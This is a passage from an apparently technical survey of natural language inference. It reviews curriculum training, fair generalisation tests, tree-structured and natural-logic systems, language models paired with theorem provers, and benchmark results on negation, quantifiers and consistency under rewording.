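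Suppose that training lasts for three passes, starts with the easiest 20% of the data, and adds the rest at a steady rate over the first two passes. Let c(t) be the fraction of the data available after t passes. If the model draws examples at random from the available data, the average number of times it sees an example is the integral of 1/c(t) over the time the example is available. For the easiest fifth, this is (2 / 0.8) · ln(1 / 0.2) + 1, or about 5. For the hardest examples, it is 1. Without a curriculum, the model would see every example three times.

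Training on easy pairs before hard ones could be a problem for rare skills. BERT gets most downward inferences wrong, so a difficulty score based on its loss would probably place MultiNLI's 77 downward pairs among the hardest. The easy-to-hard order would then reduce their influence further, unless BERT learns much more from each pair by training on it late. Debiasing instead reduces the influence of easy pairs.

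A stopping rule that monitors MultiNLI accuracy would also give little indication of whether the model was learning downward inferences. Adding HELP to BERT's training data changed its accuracy on these inferences by 47 points but its MultiNLI accuracy by only a fraction of a point.

Another option is to give difficult examples extra weight or return to them at the end. Min and colleagues mention a weighting method by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues among several attempts to improve results on HANS. This avoids showing hard examples too rarely, but it also gives more influence to mislabeled pairs, which are hard for a model because their labels are wrong.

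Hossain and Blanco used a schedule that resembles a curriculum. They first trained RoBERTa on all the affirmative interpretations together with the standard NLI data, then included fewer of the interpretations with each pass, and finally trained it on the standard data alone. This schedule orders the data by source, with the noisier examples first, rather than by difficulty. They did not compare it with a constant mixture of the same examples, so their results do not show whether the order helped.

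Order can affect what a model retains. Dasgupta and colleagues' network, for example, kept its SNLI accuracy when it learned comparisons alongside SNLI, but not when it learned them afterwards. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that long training on SNLI or MultiNLI similarly made BERTNOT forget what it had learned about negation. But continuing the negation training alongside MultiNLI did not help, so forgetting is probably not the whole explanation.

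None of these experiments compares an easy-to-hard order with a random one on negation or numbers, so they provide no evidence that a curriculum repairs either skill. A direct test would train one model on sentences without negation, then with one negation, then with two, and train another on the same sentences in random order. It would then compare the two models on sentences with three negations, or with a negation in a position that did not occur in the training data.

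## Syntactic and symbolic components

A model given more training examples still has to learn from the data which words belong together and which operator governs them. Researchers have also tried three main ways of supplying that structure directly.

- A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, passes its analysis to a set of rules, which then edit the sentence.
- A neural network combines words into phrases, and phrases into a sentence, in the order that the parse tree gives.
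- A language model translates the sentences into a formal language, and a theorem prover searches for a proof.

### Fair tests of generalisation

A model may fail on new combinations of familiar words because of the model itself or because the training data did not determine the answer. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) describes tests that rule out the second cause.

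"Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference" treats each answer as computed up a tree, where every node applies a function to the results below it. A training set is fair if it shows every function with every input it can receive. A simple program that memorises these cases can solve the whole task, as long as it is also given the tree and the correct result at each node.

Take statements of the form "if A then B", where A and B are each "true" or "false" and B may have "not" in front of it. There are eight, and these four make a fair training set:

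- if true then false
- if true then not false
- if false then true
- if false then not true

The examples in the set show "not" with both truth values and "if" with all four combinations. The program can therefore work out that "if true then not true", which is not in the set, is false, because "not true" is false and "if true then false" is false.

Some earlier tests did not meet this standard. One held back every example of a particular pair of quantifiers and then tested networks on that pair, although nothing in the training data showed how the two interact.

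For NLI, Geiger and colleagues used sentences with two quantifiers and optional negation, like those in their 2018 stress test. The grammar allows more than 10²⁶ sentence pairs, and the theorem prover Prover9 labelled the ones they used. In the hardest version, the 500,000 training pairs have only the minimum variety that fairness requires, and the 10,000 test pairs are new combinations. The networks also trained on the relations between corresponding phrases, such as "happily kicks" entailing "kicks", because a fair training set has to include these intermediate results.

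### Composing premise and hypothesis together

Two of the six networks combined premise and hypothesis in a single tree. For example, given the premise "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and the hypothesis "No tall kid does not kick some large rock", the tree calculates the relation between corresponding parts, starting with the smallest.

1. "Rock" is more general than "large rock".
2. "Kicks every rock" therefore entails "kicks some large rock". (The dataset assumes that large rocks exist.)
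3. "Happily kicks" entails "kicks", so "happily kicks every rock" entails "kicks some large rock".
4. The hypothesis negates its verb phrase, so the two verb phrases now exclude each other.
5. "Every tall kid" with one verb phrase entails "no tall kid" with another that excludes it. The label is entailment.

The table gives accuracy on the hardest test, where random guessing would get a third of the answers right. The last two rows come from a follow-up, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021).

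| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 54.0% |
| Recurrent network | 52.5% |
| Recurrent network that compares words across sentences | 47.3% |
| Separate tree for each sentence | 53.7% |
| Joint tree | 80.2% |
| Joint tree with a more powerful way of combining phrases | 90.3% |
| Two-way recurrent network (2021) | 46.3% |
| BERT (2021) | 88.5% |

A tree alone was not enough, since the network with a separate tree for each sentence did no better than an average of word vectors. Like two of the three networks in the 2018 stress test, it compresses each sentence before comparing the two, so it cannot compare their individual phrases.

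Much of the answer was built into the design of the joint trees, which matched each word in the premise to a word in the hypothesis and set the order in which phrases combine. The training data also supplied the relation between each pair of phrases, and without those labels all six networks failed on the hardest version. The joint trees still had to learn how each of the 16 pairs of quantifiers affects a relation, which is a real part of the skill. But the design would be hard to use on MultiNLI because ordinary premises and hypotheses rarely align word by word.

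Although BERT has no built-in tree, it did nearly as well as the better joint tree model. Placeholders in every empty slot gave it some help with matching by keeping corresponding words in the same positions, and it also trained on the phrase relations. To see how BERT solved the task, Geiger and colleagues copied parts of its internal state from one sentence pair to another. They found that BERT partly followed the tree calculation, while the recurrent network did not.

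*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns this copying into a training method. It copies part of the network's internal state from one input to another and trains the network to give the answer a symbolic program would give after the same change. In one test, a handwritten digit indicates which of three other digits to read, and certain digits appear in certain positions only at test time. Accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and 93.9% with the new method. Swapping parts of the training images reached 90.9%, so most of the gain on this task did not require changing the network's internal state.

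### A tree network on MED

In *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*, Chen (2021) tested a tree network on MED's upward and downward inferences. The network follows a parse of each sentence and gives more weight to the words and phrases most relevant to the sentence as a whole. It encodes the premise and hypothesis separately before comparing them.

| Model and training data | Upward | Downward | No direction | All |
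|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% | 59.9% | 71.6% |
| Tree network, MultiNLI | 54.7% | 60.4% | 37.8% | 58.6% |
| Tree network, HELP | 55.7% | 72.6% | 57.9% | 66.0% |
| Tree network, HELP and a fifth of MultiNLI | 81.4% | 74.5% | 53.8% | 75.7% |

The tree network's best overall score is about 4 points higher than BERT's, but the parse may not be the reason. BERT was trained on all of MultiNLI and the tree network on only a fifth of it, and the balance of upward and downward examples strongly affects results on MED.

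Chen also replaced the tree with an ordinary recurrent network, and overall accuracy fell from 75.7% to 58.6%. All four scores for this version match those of the full tree network trained on MultiNLI alone, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. With HELP as the only training data, the paper reports a fall from 66.0% to 49.5%, but the scores for the three groups imply about 57%. The tree probably helped, but by how much is unclear.

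### One inference in natural logic

Natural-logic systems draw inferences by editing the sentence itself, without translating it into formulas. *MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple system of this kind, which can edit the premise "Every linguist swims" into the hypothesis "Every semanticist moves".

1. A parser identifies how the words combine.
2. A second program uses the parse to mark polarity. It marks "every" and "swims" as upward and "linguist" as downward.
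3. The system looks up which words are more specific than others. Semanticists are linguists, and swimming is a way of moving. A hand-written list ranks the quantifiers: "every" implies "most", which implies "many", "a few" and "some".
4. It replaces upward words with more general ones and downward words with more specific ones. One replacement gives "Most linguists swim", "Every semanticist swims" or "Every linguist moves".
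5. A second replacement turns "Every semanticist swims" into "Every semanticist moves". This matches the hypothesis, so the label is entailment.

MonaLog also generates contradictions, for example by swapping "no" and "some" or negating the main verb. By default, it stops after two replacements and labels the pair neutral if it has not found the hypothesis. A neutral label can therefore mean that the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true, or that the system lacks a fact or rule.

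MonaLog scored 77.2% on SICK, a set of about 10,000 English sentence pairs, compared with 86.7% for BERT and 56.4% for always giving the most common label. After Hu and colleagues corrected some of the labels, MonaLog's entailment answers were right 98.5% of the time and its contradiction answers 95.0%, but it missed many pairs whose two sentences differ in structure. They also combined the two systems, using BERT whenever MonaLog answered neutral. The combination beat BERT by about a point on the corrected labels but did worse on the original ones.

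Like SNLI's labels, MonaLog's rule for negated verbs assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. SICK does not apply this assumption consistently. It labels the pair "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar" as a contradiction, but the pair about a man folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one as neutral.

### Parser errors and missing knowledge

In *NeuralLog*, Chen, Gao and Moss (2021) added a neural network that recognises paraphrases, such as "tall man" and "man who is tall". Their system searches for a series of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis, trying the sentences closest in meaning to the hypothesis first. For example, it can delete "with a red helmet" from a sentence about a motorcyclist and then replace "down the road" with "along a roadway".

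NeuralLog scored 90.3% on SICK, but only 71.4% without the paraphrase network and 74.7% without the polarity rules. On MED it scored 91.4% on upward inferences, 93.9% on downward ones and 93.4% overall, far above BERT even when BERT was trained on HELP. These scores are partly due to how MED was made, since most of its labels come from the same kind of polarity calculation that NeuralLog uses.

Errors in the parse carry over into the inference. In one SICK pair, the premise is about "a black, red, white and pink dress", and the long list of colours made the parser split the sentence into two trees. Chen and colleagues used a parser that attaches and labels about 90% of words correctly. If errors were independent, it would parse about 35% of ten-word sentences (0.9¹⁰) without a mistake. Errors tend to cluster, and many don't affect the inference, so the actual effect on inference is smaller.

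A perfect parse would not supply missing world knowledge. NeuralLog could not infer that a cyclist is performing a trick in the air from a sentence about a man doing a bicycle trick in midair, because it lacked the information that the man is a cyclist.

### Language models with theorem provers

A theorem prover can handle longer arguments than a search over single edits, but it needs the sentences in a formal language, usually first-order logic, which has symbols for "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". In LINC, a 2023 system, a language model translates the premises and the conclusion, and a prover decides whether the conclusion follows. Logic-LM, from the same year, chooses between several formal languages and has the model revise translations that the solver cannot run. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, translating directly into the prover's own syntax can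 lower accuracy.

One bad formula can spoil the translation of a whole problem, so Canoğlu and Qara (2026) check one step at a time in *Prove What You Can*.

1. A language model writes a proof as a list of steps, names the premises or earlier steps that each one uses, and answers true, false or uncertain.
2. The system translates each step separately, and Prover9 checks whether it follows from the statements it cites. Steps that fail drop out.
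3. If the model answered true or false, that answer stands. If it answered uncertain, the prover tries to prove the hypothesis, and then its negation, from the premises and the steps that passed.

They tested this on four sets of logic problems with five recent models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test set | Direct answer | Translating the whole problem | Checking steps |
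|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.0% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA | 65.4% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter | 83.2% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |

Translating the whole problem worked very well on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, whose sentences come from programs. On FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural language, it did worse than asking the model directly.

On ProverQA, the models' own answers in step 1 were right only 65.0% of the time. The models usually reasoned correctly but stopped too early and answered "uncertain", which is why a prover could help. Most of the improvement remained when the prover used only the original premises, so much of the benefit came from a second attempt at the problem. A correct final answer does not always have a proof, because the system never checks the model's "true" and "false" answers as a whole.

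Of the prover's 52 wrong changes, 41 came from translations that contradicted themselves. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover can "prove" whatever it tries first. Trying to prove both the hypothesis and its negation would expose many of these cases. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) recommends answering "uncertain" when both succeed. Its system builds each formula piece by piece from a syntax tree. This makes nearly all formulas well formed and improves accuracy of meaning by 30%, though a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning.

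Canoğlu and Qara note that general NLI datasets lack the explicit logical structure their prover needs. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" only with the added premises that dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. Logic problems state such facts, whereas readers of SNLI have to supply them from their own knowledge.

### Checking the translation

A prover guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas it received. Language models that write these formulas sometimes choose the wrong quantifier, get its scope wrong or drop a negation. To catch such errors, *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) compares the model's formula with readings from a hand-built grammar of English.

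A sentence can have several correct readings. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or other, or that one book was read by all of them:

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

The system accepts a translation if it is logically equivalent to at least one reading that the grammar allows. It rejects a translation if it has checked every reading it can handle and none matches. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

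Clark and Katz used three small language models as translators. Each cell in the table gives the share of all questions answered correctly, followed by the accuracy on only the questions the system answered.

| Translations used | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one that runs | 76.5% / 85.2% | 85.3% / 88.4% | 51.1% / 98.6% |
| Accepted ones only | 25.5% / 100% | 70.2% / 100% | 56.7% / 100% |
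| Accepted ones where available, otherwise unchecked | 79.0% / 88.0% | 92.8% / 96.1% | 87.4% / 100% |

Using only accepted translations eliminated wrong answers but left many questions unanswered, since a problem can't be answered if even one of its sentences lacks an accepted translation. If each sentence had an independent 95% chance of acceptance, only 36% of problems with 20 sentences would have every sentence accepted. Preferring accepted translations but allowing others gave the most correct answers on all three sets.

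The grammar also allows readings that people would rarely choose. For sentences like "Some cat is not friendly", the system accepted a formula meaning that no cat is friendly. Each benchmark needed its own conversion rules, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method would handle unrestricted text.

### A layer for proportions

Other researchers have built a small amount of calculation into the language model itself. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) starts from the phrase "most of most students passed". Language models typically interpret this as "most", although more than half of more than half may be only slightly more than a quarter.

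The quantifier layer estimates a proportion between 0 and 1 from the model's internal state. Eight quantifiers, from "none" to "all", each have a learned point on this scale, and the layer selects the one nearest the estimate. For "most of most", it multiplies the value for "most", about 0.78, by itself and classes the result, about 0.61, as "some".

The layer is monotone, meaning that a larger proportion never gets a smaller quantifier. This does not establish the direction of an inference. "All" is above "few" on the scale, but "All students passed" does not entail "Few students passed". The paper reports 100% on a test of quantifier entailment, but the test compares positions on the scale, so the layer passes by construction.

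After training on single quantifiers, a 7-billion-parameter model with the layer got 31.2% of new combinations right, compared with 16.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 12.5% for guessing. That comparison used the layer's own learned points to define the correct answers. With independent labels, the model scored 31.5% and a simpler version that multiplied fixed points scored 27.8%, so most of the gain came from the multiplication. The layer made almost no difference on single quantifiers.

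These results also depend on the text stating the proportion as a number. When Zhang and Alanwar used phrases such as "vast majority" instead, accuracy was 15.8%, close to guessing. It rose to 73.3% when they gave the layer the correct proportion, so the main difficulty was converting the words to a number.

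## Larger models and written reasoning

The leading AI models of late 2026 can prove hard mathematical theorems, including some that had been open conjectures for decades, so the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and the first large language models do not show what these newer models can do. It is less clear how consistently they answer when the wording of a question changes, and how far small models have caught up.

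### Size and instruction tuning

Increasing model size alone did not eliminate errors on negation. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested open models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and GPT-3 with 175 billion. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", where "painkiller" would be wrong. Larger open models gave wrong completions more often than smaller ones. On NLI pairs with negation, size made almost no difference.

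Instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow written requests, had a larger effect. The table compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned version. The first three rows show results on the pairs that Hossain and colleagues made by adding "not". The first column of scores shows what a model would get by always choosing the most common label. The last column shows scores when the prompt mentioned that the question requires reasoning about negation.

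| Test pairs | Most common label | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, negation mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI with "not" | 56.5% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| MultiNLI with "not" | 39.3% | 27.5% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| RTE with "not" | 78.9% | 21.1% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| MoNLI, negated | about 50% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

InstructGPT did much better than GPT-3 on the first three sets, but on the RTE pairs it only slightly beat always guessing the most common label, and only when the prompt mentioned negation. On MoNLI it did no better than guessing. Truong and colleagues suspect that it had learned that a dog is an animal, but wrongly inferred that someone who does not own a dog does not own an animal. InstructGPT later reached 69% on such pairs in tests by She and colleagues, with solved examples and step-by-step reasoning.

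Truong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters much more than size. Part of their evidence is the claim that FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, did better than GPT-3 on most of the NLI sets, but their table shows it ahead on only two of five. The InstructGPT results are better evidence, but that model's training data are not public and may have included similar tasks.

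Among newer instruction-tuned models, larger ones seem to handle negation better. When Yoon and colleagues put a negation into questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, the 4-billion-parameter version repeated its original answer in 61% of cases, the 12-billion version in 53% and the 27-billion version in 37%. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with overall scores above 90% mostly handled negation well, while results for weaker models varied widely. GPT-4o was an exception among the strong models, doing no better than chance on three of the seven argument patterns that involve negation when it was given no solved examples.

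### Rewording the question

No results seem to be available for the leading 2026 models on the 2018 stress tests, MED or ScoNe, and probably none on EQUATE either. The best recent evidence comes from new tests of related skills.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that he is probably there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not. The 14,320 yes-or-no questions vary the names, activities and wording. The models answered with written reasoning switched off or set as low as possible.

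A model that always answers yes can look competent if most correct answers are yes. Hasan and colleagues therefore report a "competence floor":

floor = min(accuracy when the answer is yes, accuracy when the answer is no)

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5. The table shows the floor for six models, then their accuracy on different types of question. The third and fourth columns cover questions without negation, such as "Is it true that…?"

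| Model | Floor | Accepts valid conclusions | Rejects invalid conclusions | "Is it incorrect/invalid…?" | "Is it not correct/not valid…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 97.7% | 98.0% | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.642 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.594 | 81.3% | 82.7% | 66.6% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.570 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.455 | 67.1% | 88.7% | 63.2% | 29.8% |
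| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.095 | 99.7% | 3.0% | 35.1% | 35.9% |

The smallest Qwen model answers yes to nearly every question. This is obvious from its floor but not from its overall accuracy of 54.8%. Excluding negated questions raises the number of models above 0.5 only from nine to ten, so negation does not explain the weak models' failures.

Negation explains much more about the strong models. Without negated questions, the floor would be 0.87 for Opus 4.7 and almost 0.98 for Gemma 4 31B. Their low overall floors come from negated questions about conclusions that do not follow, on which Opus 4.7 scored 24.8% and Gemma 4 31B scored 37.2%.

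Some of the labels for these questions are debatable. For example, if Savir might be at the party, is it false that he will probably be there? The benchmark's answer is yes, but the premise leaves the matter open, so in NLI terms the benchmark treats a neutral pair as a contradiction. A careful reader could answer no to both "Is it true…?" and "Is it false…?". Asking whether a conclusion is valid or invalid avoids this problem. On those questions, Gemma 4 31B made almost no errors, but Opus 4.7 scored 84% and Sonnet 4.6 88%, so debatable labels do not account for all of those two models' mistakes.

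The drop in the last column has a similar explanation. The strong models probably interpreted the question differently from how the benchmark scores it, rather than losing track of the inference. In everyday English, answering "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" means that he might. Hasan and colleagues mention this ambiguity but count that answer as wrong. Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have followed some consistent rule. Under the everyday reading, its score would be 82.5%, close to its 78.5% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid".

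Another rewording changed the content slightly. "Savir will probably come" and "Ashwin will probably come" do not imply that both will probably come, and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this kind of inference in 96.5% of cases. When the premises were that one person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, it rejected the conclusion that the person will probably do both in only 56.5% of cases. Accepting this conclusion is reasonable, because someone who gives a presentation at an event normally attends it. Opus 4.7 rejected both versions almost every time.

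Changes that should not matter mostly had little effect on accuracy. For 23 of the 29 models, replacing the letters X and Y with names from any of seven nationality groups changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

### Direct answers and written reasoning

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Jiang and Zhai compared direct answers with written reasoning on the same questions. Each problem describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people, using sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in random order, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem also has a reworded version, which changes some sentences to the form "Bob is behind Amy" and puts the sentences in a different order.

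Two wordings reveal more than one accuracy figure. Let *R* be the share of problems that a model gets right in both wordings and *U* the share that it gets right in only one. Then

average accuracy = R + U/2

On problems with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73.1%. It answered 56.8% of the problems correctly in both wordings and 32.7% correctly in only one.

Written reasoning removed most of this inconsistency for GPT-5.4, whose reasoning effort users can set. The first four rows of the table cover lines of up to 1,024 people.

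| Reasoning effort | Original wording | Reworded | Same answer to both | Reasoning tokens, original / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0 / 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 1,014 / 1,545 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1,641 / 2,718 |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2,052 / 3,455 |
| None, 2,048 people | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 0 / 0 |
| High, 2,048 people | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 15,130 / 16,641 |

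With 2,048 people, high effort helped with the original wording but not with the rewording. Length may not be the only cause, because Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these problems.

The questions GPT-5.4 failed can be answered without following a long chain of comparisons. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so one sentence about that person is enough. The failures therefore don't show that the model cannot follow such a chain. It may have trouble finding the right sentence among two thousand, or handling "behind" as the reverse of "in front of".

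A model can also run out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B was allowed 24,000 tokens per problem. At least 99.6% of the answers it finished were correct, but counting unfinished ones as errors lowers its accuracy to 87.0% on the original wording and 79.1% on the rewording.

On other tasks, written reasoning helped less. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on arguments about obligation and permission. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 78.3% to 85.9% on two-premise arguments, such as "All first-year students must submit assignments; Mia is a first-year student; so Mia must submit assignments", but only from 84.2% to 85.3% on single-premise inferences. Giving GPT-4o a solved example of each argument pattern worked better, with scores of 92.3% and 97.0%, though the model may have succeeded by matching each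 question to an example.

Reasoning even lowered some scores. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on two-premise arguments about what is certain. Ozeki and colleagues found that mistakes in intermediate steps often led to wrong conclusions. But some of the supposed mistakes are sensible. GPT-4o answered that "You must take care of your health" does not entail "You can choose to take care of your health", because a choice implies that you may also decide against it. The expected answer was entailment, since whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and more reasoning cannot resolve this disagreement about what the words mean.

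A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, so in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models for proofs that a program can check. On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. All three scored between 87% and 92% on MATH 500, which checks only final answers.

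Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that even the best models they tested often wrote proofs with faulty steps that the same models rejected when asked about those steps separately. The necessary knowledge was available to the models, but they did not use it while writing the proofs. Yuchi and colleagues found something similar with comparisons of numbers. Some of the hardest tasks were beyond every model in the study, but those models date from late 2024 to early 2026, and the field has since advanced.

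### Old test items in training data

A high score from a new model on an old test would be hard to interpret. The stress tests, MED and ScoNe have been public for years, so their items and answers may be in the text that newer models learn from. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and gets a share *a* of the others right. Its score will be

score = c + (1 − c) · a

If a model has memorised 30% of the test items and would otherwise get 70% right, it scores 79% on those items and 70% on new items of the same difficulty. The gap is *c*(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of items memorised and *a* is the model's accuracy without memorisation. A gap between old and new items is therefore a sign of memorisation, but it shrinks as the model improves and is misleading if the new items are harder.

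Training on items similar to the test items can also raise a model's score, even if the model has never seen the test items. Tan and Blanco, for example, trained encoders on the negation benchmarks' own training sets. After such training, a near-perfect score may reflect a skill as narrow as the one DeBERTa learned from MoNLI.

Hand-written programs can have the same problem. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes a tagger that marks whether a sentence position is upward or downward entailing. The tagger agrees with MED on 88.3% of the items, but its designers had revised the rules twice after checking them against MED, so its accuracy on new sentences may be lower.

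According to *LOGicalThought* (2025), the hypotheses in older NLI tests are often simple and rely on associations that language models learned in pretraining. A model may then recognise a plausible statement without working out whether it follows from the premise.

Jiang and Zhai use programs to generate new items for every test, so a model can't succeed by memorising particular answers. But the model may still be familiar with the type of problem, and new items can preserve old shortcuts. If someone reran the 2018 number test with new names and numbers, the three rules that Liu and colleagues found would still label about 82% of the items correctly. A better check also changes the sentence patterns and includes pairs on which the known shortcuts fail.

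### Small models and classifiers

Small models remain important because they are cheap to run and developers can fine-tune the open ones. Making that training carry over to new wording is harder. Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct answers about relations other than "in front of" and "behind". The model reached 100% accuracy on the relations it had trained on, but its accuracy on the two relations left out of training rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%.

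Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and agreement between four wordings of a problem, raised it to 81.2%. This model still gave inconsistent answers about long lines. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning is better in general.

Training on negation can also create a new shortcut. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one dataset and tested it on five others. Before training, the model changed its answer after a negation in 46.9% of cases. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 86.5%, but the model now relied on a few replacement answers. When its most common replacement was the answer it had to avoid, it changed its answer less often than before training.

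Their own method amplifies the change that "not" already causes in the model's scores, more strongly when the model is confident of its original answer, and trains the model to reproduce the result. After this training, the model changed its answer in 85.0% of cases on the other datasets and kept most of its variety. It also improved when the answer to avoid was its preferred one, though it still failed in more than half of these cases.

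Rezaei and Blanco's polarity prediction method trains a model to predict negation in the next sentence. Tan and Blanco extended it from three negating words to more than 200 expressions, using about 1.7 million examples. On CondaQA, the best version raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 54.1% to 68.0%, but a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained less than a point. Most of RoBERTa's gain may have little to do with negation, since ordinary next-sentence prediction on text without negation raised its score to 63.9%.

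The Llama model improved more on ScoNe, from 53.4% to 64.4%. But its score on MoNLI's negated pairs stayed near 50%, so it probably had not learned to reverse an inference after "not".

Developers still use fine-tuned NLI classifiers to check facts and filter text. The source text is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, and the program keeps the claim if the classifier predicts "entailment". A small encoder can check millions of claims quickly, but it still has the same weaknesses. Suppose the source is "The company has not sold any trucks" and the claim is "The company has not sold any vehicles". The claim does not follow, because the company may have sold cars. An encoder trained only on SNLI would probably accept it, since such models got only 6% of similar pairs right.

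A classifier's overall accuracy can hide this weakness because such claims are a small part of most text. Tan and Blanco cite an estimate that about 9% of Wikipedia sentences contain a negation. Their rarity also makes sending those claims to a larger model affordable, although a filter that searches only for "not" and "never" would miss words such as "without" and "unable".
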